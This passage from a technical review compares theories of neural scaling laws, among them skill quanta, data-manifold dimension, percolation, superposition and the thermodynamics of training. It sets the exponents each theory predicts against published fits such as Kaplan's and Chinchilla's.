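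Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with an α of 0.4. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of bits was odd or even. The network learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. The mechanism therefore works if the data has the right structure, but even here some exponents differed from the predictions. The exponent for the number of training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because the rare subtasks took less extra training than expected.

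The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, which are open language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it dropped at several. They suggest that predicting these tokens depends on several skills. That may be right, but enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve, which makes the theory hard to refute. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

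They also tried to find the skills inside the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted well and grouped the tokens whose losses responded similarly to small changes in the parameters. One group contained tokens that continued a numbered sequence. The theory implied that group sizes should fall as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.08, and they measured 1.24. Since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, the result fits any α from 0.04 to 0.44 and is a very weak test of the theory.

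The link between the two exponents allows a stricter test of the theory. The next table lists the size exponent from each published fit and the data exponent that the theory predicts from it.

| Fit | Size exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |

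In two of the three fits, the data exponent is larger than the size exponent, which the theory does not allow. The evidence from other studies is inconclusive. Sharma and Kaplan write in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) that data exponents are slightly larger in almost all cases. Michaud and colleagues report that the size exponent is larger in most results from one of the same studies, and consider the published results too messy to settle the question.

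The mismatch with the 2020 fit is weak evidence against the theory, because the theory describes only the loss above the irreducible loss, and Kaplan and colleagues included no irreducible loss in their fit. Yizhou Liu, a physicist at MIT, points out in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that leaving it out biases the exponents. For example, by the original Chinchilla formula with unlimited data, the loss falls from 2.46 to 2.04 nats as a model grows from 100 million to a billion parameters. Fitting a power law with no irreducible loss to these two values gives an exponent of 0.08, although the exponent in the formula is 0.34.

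The mismatch with the corrected Chinchilla fit is more serious, because that fit does include a floor and the gap is several times the reported error. One could repair the theory by assuming that rare skills need less text than their frequency suggests, just as they needed fewer training steps in the artificial dataset, but the theory would then no longer predict one exponent from the other.

### The geometry of the data

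Sharma and Kaplan derived a power law without assuming separate skills. They supposed that a network represents its inputs as points on a surface with d dimensions, where nearby points call for similar predictions. The network can then do well by dividing the surface into small cells and using a simple approximation in each:

1. If the cells have sides of length s, covering the surface takes about s^−d of them. The number of cells is proportional to the number of parameters N, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
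2. Within a cell, the network approximates the correct answer with a linear function. The error of this approximation is proportional to s².
3. The excess loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d).

The exponent is therefore about 4/d, or larger if the correct answer has an especially simple structure. Halving the sides of the cells takes 4 times as many cells in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. With many dimensions, making the cells even slightly smaller takes many more parameters, which would explain why scaling laws hold over a wide range of sizes.

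The theory did well in simple cases. Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks that had between 2 and 19 inputs, and the number of dimensions they measured was close to 4 divided by the exponent. Small image classifiers also roughly agreed. For language, an exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured 90 or more in the smallest version of GPT-2. This result is consistent with the theory because the formula gives only a lower limit on the exponent, but it supports the theory only weakly. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 implies only about 12 dimensions, which makes the gap wider. Within a single passage of text, the measured number was about 7, so it may be a mistake to describe language with a single number of dimensions.

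#### Spectra

A related group of theories starts from the spectrum of the data, a list of how much the data varies in each direction, from most to least. In linear models, the spectrum is closely related to the dimension of the data, according to *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021).

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) calculates the loss of a simplified network that passes its input through random functions and trains only the final step. If the spectrum follows a power law, so does the loss. The reason is much the same as in the skills theory, with directions in place of skills. A larger network captures more directions, and the loss comes from the directions it misses. The loss levels off when the power law in the spectrum ends. The best way to scale this model is to increase parameters and data at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues found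 for real language models.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) covers a wider family of random-feature models. Their error falls as a power law in whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, with an exponent that depends on the dataset. The other adds a correction with an exponent of 1. These results are exact, but they may not carry over to language models, which learn their internal features during training instead of using random ones.

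#### Percolation

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, used percolation, a standard model in physics, to combine the geometric view with the skills theory. Suppose each square of a huge board is filled at random with probability p, and neighbouring filled squares form clusters. If p is small, all clusters are limited in size. Above a critical value of p, one cluster stretches across the whole board. At the critical value, clusters of all sizes appear, and their sizes follow a power law.

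In Brill's model, the squares are possible inputs, and a cluster is a set of inputs that one rule can handle. Above the critical value, a single cluster dominates and the geometric theory applies. At the critical value, each cluster is a separate skill. This explains why skill frequencies might follow a power law, which Michaud and colleagues had to assume.

At the critical value, the theory predicts exponents of 1 for size and 0.5 for data, provided that the data has at least six dimensions and each cluster is easy enough to learn. Both are well above the Chinchilla values. Brill takes the higher data exponent as a sign that language models could still learn more efficiently from data. For size, Brill does not settle how to convert parameters into the quantity that the theory uses. If that quantity is proportional to the network's width, the predicted exponent is 0.387, close to the measured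 0.35. This match is only weak evidence for the theory, because other conversions would give other exponents. Brill tested the theory only on simulated clusters.

### Packing features into too few dimensions

In the skills and spectrum theories, a network leaves out whatever it has no room for. A real network can instead represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. GPT-2 has to do something like this, because it represents each of 50,257 tokens with 1,600 numbers, and at most 1,600 directions can be perpendicular to one another.

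Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a small network trained to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then restore the list. They made superposition weak or strong by changing one training setting. With weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and the loss depended on how common the rest were, as in the skills theory. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features, and the loss was proportional to 1/m for many distributions of feature frequency.

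The 1/m comes from geometry. The overlap between two directions is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. When many directions of length 1 are packed into m dimensions as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two is about 1/m. Activating one feature therefore also slightly activates the others, which adds a squared error proportional to 1/m. GPT-3 is 7.7 times as wide as GPT-2, so this part of the loss should shrink by the same factor.

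To test this on real models, Liu, Liu and Gore examined four families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, including GPT-2. The average squared overlap between the token directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in the width, and the Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the predicted 1. However, wider models usually have more layers too, so these fits can't show that width alone lowered the loss. Liu, Liu and Gore did not study the effect of data.

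#### Adding depth and training time

Yizhou Liu has since extended this into a theory of the whole loss, with one term each for the width m, the number of layers ℓ and the training time τ:

L = E + a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3)

Here a, b and c are fitted constants. The second term is based on the assumption that the layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out. The exponent of the third term comes from the way the network turns its scores into probabilities. As its predictions improve, the signal that drives learning fades, so progress slows.

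The parameter count N is roughly 12 × layers × width². If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). In a single pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to D, so the loss from limited training falls as D^(−1/3). The original and corrected Chinchilla exponents are all within about 0.05 of 1/3. Liu fitted the three-term formula directly to about 200 Chinchilla runs and got exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data.

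The agreement is impressive for a theory that takes its exponents from the network and not from measurements of the text. But Liu's analysis allowed a depth exponent of either 1 or 3, depending on how the layers work together, and the fit favoured 1. The data exponent also differs from 1/3 by more than its stated error, which Liu attributes to training time being only roughly proportional to the amount of data.

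The formula also explains why Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly affects its loss. In Liu's fit, the best ratio of width to depth is about 70, and any ratio from 30 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. GPT-2 (33) and GPT-3 (128) are both within this range.

### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went the other way and predicted the data exponent from two properties of the text. Their starting point is that a model with little training data can use only nearby words, because it cannot tell the weak connections between distant words from chance. The derivation has four steps:

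1. The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls as n^−β.
2. In D tokens of text, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A model can detect the real ones only up to the distance where n^−β has fallen to this level, which is proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
3. For a perfect predictor that sees the last n tokens, the average surprise of the next one approaches its floor as n^−γ.
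4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured β and γ for two collections of text.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, a model would need about 3.4 times as much text to make use of words twice as far back.

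Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The exponents they measured agreed with the predictions within the margins of error, except when they included the largest amounts of TinyStories data, where they expected the models' limited context to interfere. They also tracked the loss separately for tokens with different amounts of preceding text. These curves looked different, but nearly coincided after rescaling with β and γ. This is better evidence than the exponent alone, because the curves would be unlikely to line up by luck if the theory were wrong.

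Of all these theories, this one has had the most direct test on natural text, since nobody adjusted a constant to make the exponent fit. It still has several weak points:

- The models in these experiments could use only a few tens of preceding tokens, far fewer than fit in GPT-3's context window. The correlations in WikiText already follow a different power law beyond about 32.
- Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, so it is not purely a measurement of the text. Different kinds of model gave similar values, including one that works by counting sequences of tokens.
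- They fitted γ without subtracting a floor. This may be part of the reason why their data exponents are so much lower than the Chinchilla ones.
- The theory doesn't cover the number of parameters, so it can't explain the effect of GPT-3's size.

Cagnetta and colleagues compare their result to universality in physics. They suggest that many deep networks share an exponent on the same text, though the exponent would still change from text to text.

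### Thermodynamics of training

Two other theories use thermodynamics more literally, with quantities analogous to temperature and entropy. They describe how a single network's parameters change during training, not how the loss depends on size.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, picture the loss as a landscape in which a river runs along the bottom of a steep valley. Training slowly carries the parameters down the river. But each update uses only a small sample of text, so its direction is partly random, and the parameters also bounce between the valley walls. Across the valley, the loss is ½ax², where x is the distance from the river and a measures how steep the walls are. For the simplest training method, with a learning rate η and random variation of size σ in the updates, the bouncing settles into a spread of

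average x² ≈ ησ² / 2a

The extra loss is therefore ησ²/4, and the steepness cancels out. This corresponds to a theorem that each vibration in a gas or solid has the same average energy, however stiff the spring. In this analogy the learning rate is the temperature. Entropy measures the width of the valley and equals −½ log a, apart from constants.

They tested the formula with the smallest size of GPT-2. Over much of the range they tried, the final loss was 3.145 + 110η nats, where η was the learning rate at the end of training. Lowering that rate from 0.0006 to 0.0003 therefore reduced the loss by 0.033 nats. At very low final rates the loss rose again, because the rate had dropped too quickly for the bouncing to settle.

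Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, obtained the gas law itself. They studied networks whose output stays the same when one multiplies all the parameters by the same number. Such a network has these counterparts to the properties of a gas:

| Gas | Network |
|---|---|
| Temperature T | the learning rate, adjusted for the length of the parameter vector, times the random variation in the updates |
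| Pressure p | weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters at every step |
| Volume V | half the squared length of the parameter vector |
| Entropy S | how widely the parameters spread out once training settles down |

Random updates push the parameters outwards, and weight decay pulls them back in. Where the two balance,

pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2

and d is the number of parameters. In an image classifier with 43,692 parameters, the length of the parameter vector matched this law except when the learning rate and weight decay were both high. A less obvious prediction, about how entropy responds to the two settings, held to within about 3% after the researchers smoothed their noisy measurements.

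This is a genuine gas law for a neural network, but not the one Kaplan and colleagues were looking for, because it doesn't include the loss. The number of parameters appears only in R, where it helps determine the length of the parameter vector, and that length by itself has no effect on the output. The river valley theory does include the loss, but its experiments used only one model size. Neither theory can explain why GPT-3 predicts text better than GPT-2.

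### Which theories can be true together

The thermodynamic theories are compatible with all the others because they concern a different question. The skills and geometric theories are also compatible with each other, since Brill's percolation model includes both as special cases.

The skills theory and strong superposition can't both be the main explanation for the effect of model size. In the skills theory, the exponent depends on how common different skills are, whereas under strong superposition it hardly depends on frequency unless the frequencies fall off very steeply. Henighan and colleagues measured exponents for images that changed with the resolution, which suggests that the data matters. But they had to estimate a floor for the loss at each resolution, and errors in those estimates could explain part of the change.

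For data, Liu predicts an exponent of 1/3 for any ordinary text, while Cagnetta and colleagues predict 0.185 for one collection of text and 0.141 for another. These predictions may conflict less than they seem to, because Liu's exponent describes the number of training steps. Liu argues that a model can keep improving without new text if the text it has is good and varied enough. Cagnetta and colleagues instead varied the amount of text and made sure that training time was not the limit. An experiment that held the number of steps fixed and varied only the amount of distinct text would separate the effect of data from the effect of training time.

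The most useful experiment would measure the exponents in an artificial language whose lowest possible loss is known exactly, like Kühn and Rosenow's tree language. Researchers could make several such languages, varying the rule frequencies and the decay of correlations separately, and train the same transformer design on each at many widths. If the loss above the minimum always fell as 1/m, where m is the width, the superposition theory would be right about width. If the exponent changed with the rule frequencies, the skills theory would be better supported. The same experiment could test whether the data exponent equals γ/(2β).

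It would not show whether models learn in discrete steps. To test that, researchers would have to train several models of each size with different random seeds and check whether the loss on a given token drops at the same size for every seed.
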